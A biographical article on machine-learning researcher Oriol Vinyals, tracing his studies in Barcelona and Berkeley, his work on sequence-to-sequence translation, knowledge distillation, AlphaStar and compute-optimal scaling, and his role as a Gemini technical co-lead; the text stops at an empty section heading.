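# Oriol Vinyals: education, research and leadership from Barcelona to Gemini and Discovery Loop

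## Education in Barcelona, San Diego and Berkeley

Oriol Vinyals (born in 1983 in Sabadell, a city near Barcelona) is a machine learning researcher and a co-founder of the AI company Discovery Loop. He studied telecommunications engineering and mathematics at the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya (UPC) in Barcelona, moved to the United States in 2006, and completed a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2013. That year he joined Google Brain, Google's deep learning laboratory. In 2016 he moved to DeepMind, a Google-owned laboratory in London, and from 2023 he was a technical co-lead of Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. He left Google in August 2026 to start Discovery Loop with three colleagues.

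*Oriol Vinyals* (2025), a profile in the Catalan newspaper Ara, gives his birthplace as Sabadell. Older pages often give Barcelona, possibly because of how he has described his origins. He told David Beyer in a 2016 O'Reilly interview that he was "originally from Barcelona", and in IEEE Signal Processing Society's *Industry Leaders in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (2022) he said he grew up there.

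### Barcelona

Vinyals gave the fullest account of his student years in his speech when UPC awarded him an honorary doctorate in November 2025, published in UPC's *Oriol Vinyals, doctor honoris causa* (2025). The speech was ceremonial and recalled events some two decades old, but most of its stories are at his own expense. At secondary school he studied only the night before an exam and cared a good deal about his ranking in StarCraft, a strategy video game. At university, where he began with telecommunications engineering, he thought it a miracle that he did not fail most of his first-term subjects. He then began studying a week before exams, using friends' notes because his own handwriting was illegible. One professor, Ignacio Gracia, read out his midterm mark of 2 out of 10 to the class. Vinyals went on to get the highest grade of all the students and his first honours distinction.

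In his second year, Vinyals decided that engineering alone would not give him strong enough foundations, so he applied for a double degree in telecommunications and mathematics through the CFIS, UPC's honours centre for interdisciplinary study. Tomás Lozano-Pérez, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the opening lecture of the centre's first course, on AI, its overlaps with other sciences, and teaching machines to learn as well as calculate.

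This addressed a frustration Vinyals had felt since boyhood. He liked big questions such as relativity and black holes, but each seemed to require ten years of study before he could begin working on it. A machine that could learn might do the studying for him. He remembers the thought forming quietly and gradually, though he also says that the lecture changed everything.

The university's rector gives a slightly different order of events. In *Discurs del rector Francesc Torres a l'acte d'investidura Oriol Vinyals*, Torres (2025) says that Vinyals still had doubts about the double degree when he heard the lecture, which settled them. Vinyals told the IEEE Signal Processing Society that the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* had made him curious about AI as a child, so the lecture probably gave direction to an existing interest.

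### Carnegie Mellon and San Diego

Vinyals told Beyer that he spent nine months at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where he did his final-year project. The subject was most likely image classification. The CMU Robotics Institute lists him among past staff on its page for a project called *Learning Kernel Expansions for Image Classification*, and a conference paper with the same title followed in June 2007. The place and dates fit, but no source explicitly identifies this as his undergraduate project.

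The paper deals with kernel machines, which were then among the best tools for recognising objects in pictures. A kernel is a formula that scores how similar two examples are, and a kernel machine classifies a new image by using that formula to compare it with the training images. Performance depends heavily on which kernel the engineer picks and how it is set. De la Torre Frade and Vinyals (2007) gave the kernel adjustable parameters and tuned them with a gradient, the direction of change that improves the result fastest. They tried the method on synthetic data and on finding pedestrians and mouths in images. The method had the computer learn a useful representation of the data, which is much of what neural networks do, although this was not yet work on neural networks.

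He then took a master's in computer science at the University of California, San Diego. UC San Diego's *CSE students* (2020) dates the degree to 2009. In the university's computer science alumni magazine, he said that a class on computer architecture, the design of processors and memory, filled a gap in his Spanish training, and he credited it for his DeepMind team's later work on machine learning for computer systems. He said it also mattered later that Roger Levy, then in the linguistics department, introduced him to natural language processing, the computer treatment of human language.

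### Berkeley and the StarCraft competition

Vinyals began his doctorate at Berkeley in 2009 and soon returned to StarCraft, a game in which players gather resources, build an army and fight in real time on a map they can only partly see. In 2010, researchers at UC Santa Cruz organised a contest for programs that played it. A Berkeley team under Dan Klein, a computer science professor, entered a program called the Overmind. It won the full-game tournament, which was double-elimination with best-of-five matches (UC Santa Cruz, *StarCraft AI Competition Results*, 2010).

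MIT Technology Review's *Oriol Vinyals* credits Vinyals with helping to create a StarCraft program, the Overmind, at Berkeley. First-hand accounts describe a narrower role, so it is safer to call him the team's sparring partner and adviser. A team member, writing in Ars Technica (*Skynet meets the Swarm*), describes him as the team's human expert, once the top player in Spain and among the top 16 in Europe, against whom they tested the program. It took dozens of matches before the Overmind beat him, three days before the final deadline. Vinyals told Groot in *Checking in with the DeepMind StarCraft II Team*, an interview for the game's publisher, that a friend had asked him to look at the group's approach and that the others named him the "coach".

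People had written most of the program's strategy as rules, such as what to build and when. The program learned only the fine control of its main flying unit, the mutalisk. Vinyals told Groot that an opponent could study a program with two or three fixed plans and find its weak points. He took a different approach at DeepMind with AlphaStar, which learned the game from data and play.

### Neural networks and the acoustic model

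His doctoral research was mostly about speech and relied on a few ideas that also underlie his later work. A neural network is a program made of layers of simple numerical units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the layer below by a connection strength (a "weight"), adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed curve. The weights are set automatically during training, when a training program repeatedly compares the network's output with the right answer for many examples and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Deep learning is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers, each transforming the output of the layer below.

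A speech recogniser of around 2010 cut the sound into short slices, or frames, and summarised each in a few dozen numbers. The acoustic model then estimated which speech sound, or "phone", each frame belonged to. A decoder combined those estimates with knowledge of how sounds make up words and chose the most likely sequence of words. Engineers had long used Gaussian mixtures for the acoustic model, which describe each sound by a set of overlapping bell curves.

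While Vinyals was a student, deep networks were replacing speech recognition's Gaussian mixtures, which are combinations of bell curves. Seltzer, Li and colleagues at Microsoft (2013) reported that deep networks recognised large-vocabulary speech significantly better than either Gaussian mixtures or shallow networks. Their explanation was that small disturbances in the sound matter less with each layer, so a different voice or a noisy room does less harm.

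### The thesis

Nelson Morgan supervised the thesis, *Beyond Deep Learning: Scalable Methods and Models for Learning*, which Vinyals finished in 2013. Its two main applications were acoustic modelling and object recognition in images. Vinyals listed his contributions in the abstract of a talk at Berkeley that October, *Beyond Deep Learning* (Vinyals, 2013): faster and more robust ways to train deep networks, a simplified deep architecture that is easy to train, and a theoretical argument for depth. He also described tests on speech recognition to check the choices of architecture.

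The theoretical part concerns sparse coding, which describes each input as a mixture of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Vinyals treated it as a network with a single hidden layer between input and output. He derived a mathematical bound that shows a fundamental limitation of such shallow systems, and took it as a justification for deeper ones. A limit on one family of shallow systems does not prove that a deep network will do better on a real task, so the case for deeper networks depends heavily on the experiments.

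#### Faster training

The training method is the best documented of the contributions. *Krylov Subspace Descent for Deep Learning* (Vinyals and Povey, 2011) starts from a standard difficulty. Following the gradient, g, downhill is the simplest way to train a network, but it can be slow when the error surface is steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. Newton's method corrects for this by changing the weights by −αH⁻¹g, where α is a step size and H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the surface curves. But H has one entry for every pair of weights. The network that Vinyals and Povey trained on spoken digits had about 2.4 million weights, so its Hessian would have had more than five trillion entries.

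An existing method, Hessian-free optimisation, avoids this problem because a computer can multiply H by a vector without storing H. But it needs a damping constant that has to be adjusted by rules of thumb throughout training. Vinyals and Povey instead computed a small set of promising directions, usually g, Hg, H²g and so on up to H¹⁹g, and added the direction of the previous step. They then searched for the combination of these directions that gave the lowest error on a subset of the training data. The possible combinations include the step that Hessian-free optimisation would reach after the same number of iterations with any damping constant, so nobody has to choose one. The drawback is that the computer must store about twenty vectors, each as long as the full list of weights.

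They compared the two methods on six tasks, including recognizing handwritten digits and speech. The new method took between a fifth and seven tenths of the time the other took, and had lower error on held-out data in five of the six tasks. On the sixth, a set of artificial curves, its error was 0.25 against 0.19. One task again used StarCraft, and involved predicting from the first five minutes of a game which of eight strategies the opponent had chosen. Error fell from 11% to 5%, but that is a difference of only six games in a test set of 100, and the network had just one layer of ten hidden units. This experiment is better evidence of Vinyals's own StarCraft research at Berkeley than the Overmind is.

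#### An experiment on noisy speech

In *Revisiting Recurrent Neural Networks for Robust ASR* (automatic speech recognition), Vinyals, Ravuri and Povey (2012) applied a variant of such training methods to the problem that a recogniser that works well in a quiet room may fail in a street. Using Aurora2, a collection of spoken digit strings, they trained every system on 8,440 clean sentences and tested it on 56,056 sentences with eight kinds of noise, from subway to restaurant, at seven levels.

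The baseline recogniser used standard sound features alone. The other systems added a neural network's estimates of the phones to those features. One network had a single hidden layer. Two had three hidden layers; for one of these the researchers used pretraining, which prepares the layers one at a time before training the whole, and for the other they relied on the better training method alone. The last was a recurrent network, which reads the frames in order and carries a memory forward. Its hidden state at time t is

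hₜ = tanh(W₁xₜ + W₂hₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the current frame, hₜ₋₁ is the state one frame earlier, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, and tanh is the fixed curve. The table gives word error rates, averaged over the eight noises. At 0 dB the noise is as loud as the speech.

| Noise level | Standard features only | One hidden layer | Deep, pretrained | Deep, no pretraining | Recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
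| Clean | 1.60% | 1.56% | 0.88% | 0.78% | 0.70% |
| 20 dB | 5.33% | 3.68% | 2.69% | 3.05% | 3.59% |
| 15 dB | 14.77% | 7.47% | 6.35% | 6.38% | 6.89% |
| 10 dB | 36.59% | 16.63% | 15.26% | 14.61% | 14.77% |
| 5 dB | 66.65% | 36.82% | 34.34% | 32.09% | 30.94% |
| 0 dB | 86.98% | 63.80% | 61.43% | 58.98% | 57.19% |
| −5 dB | 94.01% | 87.09% | 85.71% | 84.42% | 81.51% |

The case for depth looks strong on clean speech, where the shallow network barely helped and the deep and recurrent ones cut errors roughly in half. It is weaker in moderate noise. At 10 dB, the shallow network alone cut the error from 36.59% to 16.63%, and depth cut it by only about two more points. The recurrent network was best on clean speech and in heavy noise but did worse than both deep networks at 20 and 15 dB. Vinyals and colleagues conceded that the heavy-noise scores were still too poor for most practical uses.

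Vinyals also tested networks of different depths on the same digits, keeping the total number of weights fixed, so deeper networks had narrower layers. Adding layers helped only up to a point, and the best number of layers varied with the noise level.

The recurrent network's memory mattered more than the researchers had expected. In a separate test on clean speech, they measured how often the network assigned a frame to the wrong phone. Adding the link between frames reduced the error from 18.8% to 11.8%. Giving the network four frames of lookahead brought it to 10.2%, and running it through a whole utterance, instead of resetting its memory every 60 frames, brought it to 8.5%. However, the error stayed above 40% unless they first trained the network with the link cut.

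#### From Berkeley to Google

Many of these results came out of collaborations. Vinyals worked at the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) in Berkeley, and Povey was at Microsoft Research. In his thesis abstract, Vinyals also names Google Research among his partners and says that products and datasets had used many of his contributions. In *Recurrent neural networks for noise reduction in robust ASR* (2012), he worked with Maas, Quoc Le and colleagues to train a recurrent network on paired noisy and clean recordings to predict the clean sound features from the noisy ones. Le later worked with him on translation at Google and co-founded Discovery Loop.

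During his doctorate he also interned at Microsoft and Google. At Google he worked with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who got him interested in deep learning, he told Beyer. By then he had decided to work in industry, and he joined Google full time in 2013.

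## Research at Google Brain and DeepMind: translation, distillation and StarCraft

Vinyals did his best-known research at Google Brain and DeepMind. His Google Research biography lists sequence-to-sequence learning and knowledge distillation among his contributions and calls him the lead researcher of AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft II. He did the first two at Google Brain, using recurrent networks and acoustic models, which he knew from his doctorate.

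### Sequence-to-sequence learning

In 2014 a standard deep network needed inputs and outputs of a fixed size, which suits pictures better than sentences. A recurrent network, like the one Vinyals had tried on noisy speech, accepts input of any length. But in its basic form it gives one output per input step, so the engineer has to know in advance which output belongs to which input. This doesn't work for translation, because a French sentence may differ from the English one in length and word order.

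Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, divided translation between two LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which are recurrent networks with memory cells that can hold information over many steps. Ilya Sutskever was a colleague at Google who later co-founded OpenAI. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) describes Quoc Le as a co-founder of Google Brain.

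The first network reads the English sentence one word at a time. Its final state, a list of 8,000 numbers, is a vector v that stands for the whole sentence. The second network starts from v and writes the French. At each step it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, based on v and on the words already written. The probability of a complete translation is the product of these:

p(y₁, …, y_T′ | x₁, …, x_T) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | v, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

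where the x's are the English words and the y's the French ones. The vocabulary includes an end marker, and the translation stops when the network chooses it. Always taking the likeliest next word can lead to a poor sentence, so the program keeps several partial translations, extends each of them, and discards all but the most probable.

The researchers trained the system on 12 million sentence pairs. It had 384 million weights and took about ten days to train on a machine with eight graphics processors. Its French vocabulary had only 80,000 words, and it put a marker in place of any other word. In one test sentence it gave an Audi board member's first name correctly but replaced his surname, Hackenberg, with the marker.

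#### Why reversing the sentence helped

The system worked much better when the first network received the English words in reverse order. Suppose the English words a, b, c correspond to the French words α, β, γ. In the normal order, a b c α β γ, each word is three places from its translation. In the order c b a α β γ, the distances are one, three and five. The average is still three, but a is now next to α. Training works by tracing an error in the output back to its cause, and this is easier over one step than over three. Once the network has learned the nearby pairs, it can learn the distant ones more easily.

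Sutskever, Vinyals and Le believed this but said they had no complete explanation. They had expected reversal to help the beginning of each translation and hurt the end. But translations of long sentences also improved, and the system lost little accuracy on even the longest.

The table gives scores on a standard English-to-French test. BLEU ranges from 0 to 100 and measures how many short sequences of words a translation shares with a human one. The baseline was a phrase-based system, the dominant method at the time, which builds translations from a large table of phrase pairs.

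| System | BLEU |
|---|---|
| One network pair, English in normal order | 26.17 |
| One network pair, English reversed | 30.59 |
| Phrase-based baseline | 33.30 |
| Five network pairs averaged, English reversed | 34.81 |
| Baseline's candidate translations, rescored by the five pairs | 36.5 |
| Best system in the 2014 competition | 37.0 |

A single pair of networks lost to the baseline, and the well-known win needed five pairs. The best competition entry, also phrase-based, still scored higher. The result mattered because a fairly untuned system with no phrase table or grammar rules had beaten a respectable conventional one.

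Sutskever and colleagues credit Kalchbrenner and Blunsom as the first to turn a whole input sentence into a vector, and note that Cho and colleagues had used a similar pair of networks, mainly to support a phrase-based translation system. They describe their second network as essentially a recurrent language model that starts from the input sentence.

#### From one vector to the Transformer

The weak point was v, because a sentence of five words or fifty had to fit into the same 8,000 numbers. Attention removes this limit. For each word it produces, the second network takes a weighted average of the first network's states for all the source words, with the most weight on those that matter for the next word. Bahdanau and colleagues were already trying this in 2014. In *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015), on English-to-German translation, reversing the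 source added 1.3 BLEU points and, after another improvement to training, attention added a further 2.8.

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, then dropped recurrence. Their network, the Transformer, uses only attention to relate words to one another. A single Transformer scored 41.8 on the English-to-French task after training for three and a half days on eight graphics processors, though the processors had also improved since 2014. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019), a set of tests for comparing how fast computers train networks, included Google's translation system GNMT as its only recurrent network and noted that it was less accurate than the Transformer.

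Mainstream translation systems no longer use LSTMs or the reversal trick, but the original Transformer kept the earlier division between one part that read the source and another that wrote the translation.

### Knowledge distillation

Averaging five networks gave the best result in the translation comparison, but it required running all five for every sentence. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean found a way to keep most of the benefit while running only one network. Vinyals had worked with Hinton as an intern, and Jeff Dean had recruited Vinyals to Google. The paper lists Hinton and Vinyals as equal contributors.

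Distillation uses information that ordinary training throws away. In Quanta Magazine's *How Distillation Makes AI Models Smaller and Cheaper*, Vinyals said that standard training penalised a network equally for confusing a dog with a fox and for confusing a dog with a pizza. But a trained network shown a dog gives "fox" a higher probability than "pizza", and a small "student" network can learn from those probabilities as well as from the right answer.

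The difficulty is that a good "teacher" is usually so confident that its probabilities for wrong answers are almost zero and have hardly any effect on training. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean dealt with this by adjusting the last step of the network, the softmax, which converts a raw score zᵢ for each class into a probability qᵢ:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

T, the temperature, is normally 1. Raising it brings the probabilities closer together. Suppose a teacher model receives a picture of a dog and produces the raw scores below.

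| Class | Raw score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 6 | 95.0% | 66.5% |
| Fox | 3 | 4.7% | 24.5% |
| Pizza | 0 | 0.2% | 9.0% |

At T = 1, a student trained to match these figures would learn little more than that the answer is "dog". At T = 3, the ranking is the same, but the gap between fox and pizza is about 15 percentage points, large enough to affect the student's weights.

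The student trains at the same high temperature used for the teacher's probabilities, then runs at T = 1 after training. If the correct labels are available, it trains on those too, usually with a much lower weight. The gradients from the teacher's probabilities shrink roughly as 1/T², so the researchers multiplied them by T² to keep their balance with the gradients from the correct labels steady when the temperature changed.

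This was a development of existing work. Hinton and colleagues credit Rich Caruana and his collaborators, who in 2006 had already compressed a group of models into one. Caruana's method had the student match the teacher's raw scores directly. The 2015 paper shows that this is what distillation becomes at very high temperatures. If vᵢ is the teacher's score, zᵢ the student's and N the number of classes, and both sets of scores average zero, the slope of the training error C is approximately

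∂C/∂zᵢ ≈ (zᵢ − vᵢ) / (NT²),

so training simply pulls each student score towards the teacher's. A lower temperature pays less attention to very negative scores, which ordinary training barely constrains and which may be mostly noise. This helped when the student was tiny. With only 30 units in each of two layers, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked best.

#### Digits and speech

The first experiments used handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. The smaller network made 74 errors when trained to match the large network's outputs at a temperature of 20.

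The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still learned something about 3s from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits. It got 133 of the 1,010 test 3s wrong, mostly because its bias toward "3" was too low. After the researchers raised this bias, which is a single number, it got only 14 wrong. They chose the size of the increase using the test set, which makes the result look somewhat better than it should, but changing one number is unlikely to have taught the network what a 3 looks like.

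The more practical test was on speech, using a slightly outdated version of the acoustic model in Android's voice search as the baseline. This model had eight hidden layers and about 85 million weights, and was trained on about 2,000 hours of English. The team trained ten copies from different random starting points, averaged their predictions and distilled the average into one network of the original size.

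| System | Frames classified correctly | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| One network, ordinary training | 58.9% | 10.9% |
| Ten networks averaged | 61.1% | 10.7% |
| One distilled network | 60.8% | 10.7% |

The distilled network kept 1.9 of the 2.2 points that averaging had gained in frame accuracy, and it needed a tenth of the computation to run. The word error rate, which is what users would notice, improved by only 0.2 points. The researchers attributed this small gain to having trained the networks to label frames, which is only a step towards getting words right.

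A second speech experiment gave a much larger effect. Trained on 3% of the data, the network reached 44.5% frame accuracy with ordinary labels and 57.0% with a teacher's probabilities, close to the 58.9% from the full data. The teacher had seen all the data, so the result shows how much a teacher can pass on through a small fraction of the examples, not that speech recognition needs only 3% of the data.

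#### How companies use it now

A conference rejected the paper, and Vinyals, discouraged, turned to other topics. Distillation caught on as models grew and became expensive to run. In 2018 Google introduced BERT, a language model it later used in web search. In 2019 other developers distilled BERT into the smaller DistilBERT. Quanta Magazine reported that Google, OpenAI and Amazon were selling distillation as a service by 2025.

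The term "distillation" now also covers training a student on a model's written answers. The 2015 method needs the teacher's probabilities, which an outsider cannot get from a closed model, but an outsider can send the model many questions and collect its answers. In early 2025, unnamed sources alleged that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's o1 model without permission. Researchers at Berkeley's NovaSky lab used distillation to train Sky-T1, a model that reasons in steps, for less than $450.

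### AlphaStar

Vinyals told Scientific American (*AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*) that while working on Overmind at Berkeley he had begun to think a StarCraft program should learn, but "it was just too early". In November 2016, the year he moved to DeepMind, DeepMind and the game's publisher, Blizzard, announced a joint project on StarCraft II.

StarCraft is hard for a program to learn because feedback comes late. A player chooses from around 10²⁶ possible actions at any moment and must act thousands of times before finding out who won. Much of the map is hidden, and no single strategy beats all the others. A program that started with random moves would almost never get a win to learn from.

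#### Imitation, then a league

DeepMind therefore first trained AlphaStar's neural network on nearly a million human games to predict what the player would do next. The network received a list of visible units and their properties instead of the screen image. A Transformer processed the list, an LSTM kept a memory of the game so far, and the network produced each action as a short sequence of instructions, much as a translation system produces words. *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's account of the final version, reports that imitation alone produced an agent better than 84% of active players.

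DeepMind then used reinforcement learning. The obvious method is self-play, in which an agent plays copies of itself and adjusts its weights towards whatever wins. In StarCraft, the agent can end up cycling through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an agent that favours rock learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again, and each time forgets how to beat the strategies that came before. DeepMind found that a standard remedy, playing against a mixture of all the agent's past versions, was not enough.

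The team's solution was a league, a large population of agents that play one another. The main agents try to beat everyone. Others, called exploiters, try only to find the main agents' weaknesses, even with strategies that would lose to most other opponents. A main agent that keeps losing to an odd early attack, for example, has to learn a defence. DeepMind compares exploiters to friends who help a player train by exposing flaws in their game. A form of distillation also kept the agents exploring near human strategies, so they did not abandon everything they had learned from the replays.

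#### The first matches and the fairness dispute

AlphaStar first played professionals in private matches in December 2018. It beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0, though he was not playing his usual race, one of three in the game. After about another week of training, it also beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, one of the strongest players in the world, 5–0. According to *AlphaStar*, DeepMind's January 2019 announcement of these results, each agent had experienced up to 200 years of play. MaNa then won a live exhibition game against a newer version that had trained for only seven days and had to move a camera around the map, as human players do.

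Many players thought the private matches had been unfair. AlphaStar had seen every visible part of the map at once, without a camera, and seemed to control its units faster and more precisely than a person could. DeepMind replied that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, against 390 for MaNa, and took 350 milliseconds to react. The company concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions. Five days later it clarified that, in bursts, AlphaStar's effective speed was sometimes higher than either human player's.

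The main issue was AlphaStar's short bursts of speed. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) reviewed the replays and found that MaNa was fastest early in the game, when he was switching between groups of units to little purpose, while AlphaStar was fastest in battle, when every action mattered. In each of its wins over MaNa, AlphaStar had a five-second burst of nearly 500 actions a minute or more. In 15 games between fast professionals, Korzekwa found nobody who clearly exceeded 400 to 450 in combat. He judged by eye what counted as combat and said he was no expert on the game, so the figures are approximate. But the gap is wide enough that DeepMind's first explanation looks too favorable to AlphaStar, and the average speeds it quoted were the wrong comparison.

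#### The final version

For the next test, DeepMind required the new AlphaStar to use a camera and limited it to 22 actions in any five seconds. A professional player approved these limits. The game's own speed counter can count one such action as up to three, so the cap is looser than it sounds. Still, in the replays Korzekwa saw from players who believed they had faced the new version, its speed peaked at 380 actions a minute, and that peak came outside combat. The new version also had to play all three races, while the earlier one had played only Protoss.

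From July 2019, AlphaStar played anonymously on Blizzard's European servers against people who had opted in to possibly facing it. After 50 games, players identified it by noticing three accounts with identical numbers of games, and DeepMind began switching accounts. Scientific American reports that the final version won 61 of 90 games against high-ranking opponents and placed in the top 0.15% of about 90,000 players in the region. DeepMind ranked it above 99.8% of active players and at Grandmaster level, the game's top league, with every race. The results appeared in *Nature* that October.

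AlphaStar did not beat the best player in the world. Dave Churchill, an AI researcher at Memorial University of Newfoundland, called it the strongest StarCraft program so far but said it was vulnerable to unfamiliar strategies and not close to world-champion level. Korzekwa had noticed similar lapses in the online replays, such as an agent walling itself into its own base. The exploiters had made the main agents more robust, but they could miss weaknesses.

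DeepMind considered the StarCraft challenge complete. Each AlphaStar network played one race in one game, and Vinyals later worked on much more general systems. In the honorary doctorate speech that UPC published, he described the move from specialist programs to a single general model as a "monumental leap".

### His part in larger projects

AlphaStar is the large DeepMind project of this period that Vinyals clearly led, jointly with David Silver. He had a smaller role in several other famous systems. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), on a program that solves programming-contest problems, names David Choi as technical lead and describes Vinyals as an early advocate who advised the project throughout and helped with its management and writing. On AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, he is listed 30th of 34 authors in *Highly accurate protein structure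 prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), and UPC says in its tribute only that he "contributed collaboratively". He was also one of many authors on TensorFlow, Google's software library for building neural networks, and one of several on WaveNet, which generates speech. Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* gives the leading role on WaveNet to Koray Kavukcuoglu.

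## From research scientist to Gemini co-lead

Vinyals joined Google as a research scientist and left thirteen years later as a vice-president who shared the technical lead of Gemini.

### Posts and titles

Vinyals already had an offer from Google while he was writing his thesis, but he was also considering another company. Jeff Dean phoned to persuade him, in 2012 as far as Dean remembers. The story comes from a May 2026 conversation between the four Gemini leads, which The Transcript Desk published as *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*. Vinyals recalled a lot of back and forth before he accepted. In 2013 he joined a Google Brain team small enough to fit in one 30-person office. The transcript's speaker labels are unreliable (one joke is attributed to Koray Kavukcuoglu in one place and Vinyals in another), but these details fit only Vinyals.

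He and Dean soon started two projects together, one of them on distillation. Vinyals found Google's C++ code difficult after academia, so he sat at Dean's desk while Dean wrote the code. When they ran out of processors, Dean doubled their share by changing a number on an internal web page. Vinyals remembers training 50 specialist networks on 300 million images and distilling them into one. The 2015 distillation paper reports 61 specialists and 100 million images, and says that the specialists had yet to be distilled back into one network. Vinyals may have been thinking of later work.

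In 2016 Beyer introduced him as a research scientist on the DeepMind team. A biography for Khipu, a Latin American AI conference, lists him as a senior staff research scientist. The biography is undated but probably from 2019, because it includes AlphaStar's win over a top professional, announced in January of that year, but not the Grandmaster result of that October.

UC San Diego's alumni magazine listed Vinyals as "principal scientist/director" around 2020. In 2022, MIT Technology Review still listed him as principal scientist and leader of the deep learning team, while the Lex Fridman Podcast introduced him that July as research director. The two titles evidently overlapped.

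The earliest biography to call him a vice-president seems to be the one for his episode of the technology podcast No Priors. The episode dates from 2023 or later, because he discussed the formation of Gemini in it. By December 2024 he was "VP of Drastic Research", according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.0 and the evolution of agentic AI with Oriol Vinyals* (2024). Ara's 2025 profile dates his vice-presidency from 2016, which is at least six years too early. The newspaper probably attached his current title to the year he moved to London.

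Vinyals told Ara that he always chooses places where people work on something new to him. At Google Brain that was deep learning, and at DeepMind it was reinforcement learning.

### General models before Gemini

In 2022, three years after AlphaStar, Vinyals co-wrote two DeepMind papers that pointed towards general models. Each had about twenty authors and he was not the first author on either, so they are better evidence of the direction of his work than of what he personally invented.

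#### Gato

*A Generalist Agent*, published by Reed, Zolna and colleagues in May 2022, describes Gato, a single Transformer with 1.2 billion weights that learned 604 control tasks, from Atari games to stacking blocks with a robot arm. Gato could also caption pictures and hold a simple conversation.

The researchers made this possible by turning all the data into one kind of sequence. They cut text into pieces of words and images into small patches, and rounded continuous measurements, such as the angle of a robot's joint, to one of 1,024 values. Gato then learned to predict the next item, much as a language model does. Its predictions could be words, which formed written text, or button presses and joint movements, which the game or robot carried out. The observations that resulted from these actions then became part of the sequence.

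Gato reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of the 604 tasks, a broad result, though half an expert's score is far from mastery. It showed that one network could hold many skills, but it learned control mostly by imitating recordings of specialist agents, many of which had first been trained for those tasks with reinforcement learning. Vinyals and Fridman spent about 35 minutes on Gato in their July 2022 interview.

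#### How to divide computing power

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, appeared in March 2022 and had more influence. A company with a fixed amount of computing power can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. The cost of training is roughly

C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens, the pieces of words in the training text. OpenAI researchers had advised in 2020 that most of any extra computing power should go into a larger model. With ten times the power, their rule made the model about five and a half times larger and the text less than twice as long.

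The DeepMind team trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and came to a different answer: N and D should grow equally. With ten times the power, each should grow by about √10, or 3.2 times. One of their three methods fitted a formula to the training error L:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

The first term is error that no amount of training removes. The second is error from the model being too small, and the third is error from too little training text. They tested their advice by training a new model, Chinchilla, with about the same computing power as DeepMind's earlier Gopher. The table shows the formula's results for both models' sizes, along with their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

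| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Penalty for limited text | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| MMLU score | 60.0% | 67.5% |

Almost all of Gopher's avoidable error came from training on too little text. Chinchilla's smaller size raised its error slightly, but training on more text lowered it by much more. Because Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size, it also took much less compute to run.

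In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI re-examined the formula and found that its constants fit the data poorly, although their corrected version still supported increasing model size and training text about equally. The rule considers only the computing power used for training, so a company that expects heavy use may do better to train an even smaller model on even more text.

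### Gemini

By early 2023, Dean was helping to steer Google Brain's large language models, PaLM and PaLM 2, and Vinyals was leading similar efforts at DeepMind. Dean wrote a half-page memo arguing that it was silly to split the company's best ideas and computing power between teams that hardly collaborated. Google merged the two laboratories that April. The name Gemini, Latin for "twins", refers to the two laboratories.

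In a conversation published by The Transcript Desk, Vinyals gave a practical argument for a single model. Google's products already contained many machine learning models, so one model that was better than the average of them would improve many products at once, even if nobody yet knew whether a product could be built around it. A drawback of the merger was that large teams in London and California had to work together across an eight-hour time difference.

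#### What a technical co-lead did

The first Gemini technical report, from December 2023, lists Dean and Vinyals as overall technical leads, responsible for the technical direction of the whole project. Programme leads organised the work, and others led areas such as vision, data and safety. The report describes contributions within each role as equal and lists the names in random order. It does not show which technical decisions Vinyals made.

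Later author lists are even less helpful. The 2025 Gemini 2.5 report has more than 3,000 authors, and the initials of the first twenty spell "Gemini models can think".

Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the Transformer, became Gemini's third co-lead in August 2024. He had left Google in 2021 to co-found the chatbot company Character.AI. Wikipedia lists him, Dean and Vinyals as technical leads as of that month, and the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Two of Gemini's co-leads on Google's path to AGI* describes Dean and Shazeer as co-leads.

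The May 2026 conversation has the clearest account of who did what. Dean was thinking about future chips for running models, and Shazeer concentrated on the models themselves. Vinyals had also worked on models but was now focusing on agents, programs that carry out tasks by taking a series of actions. Kavukcuoglu oversaw the overall direction and the fit with Google's products. Shazeer left for OpenAI in mid-2026, and Vinyals left Google that August.

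#### Distillation again

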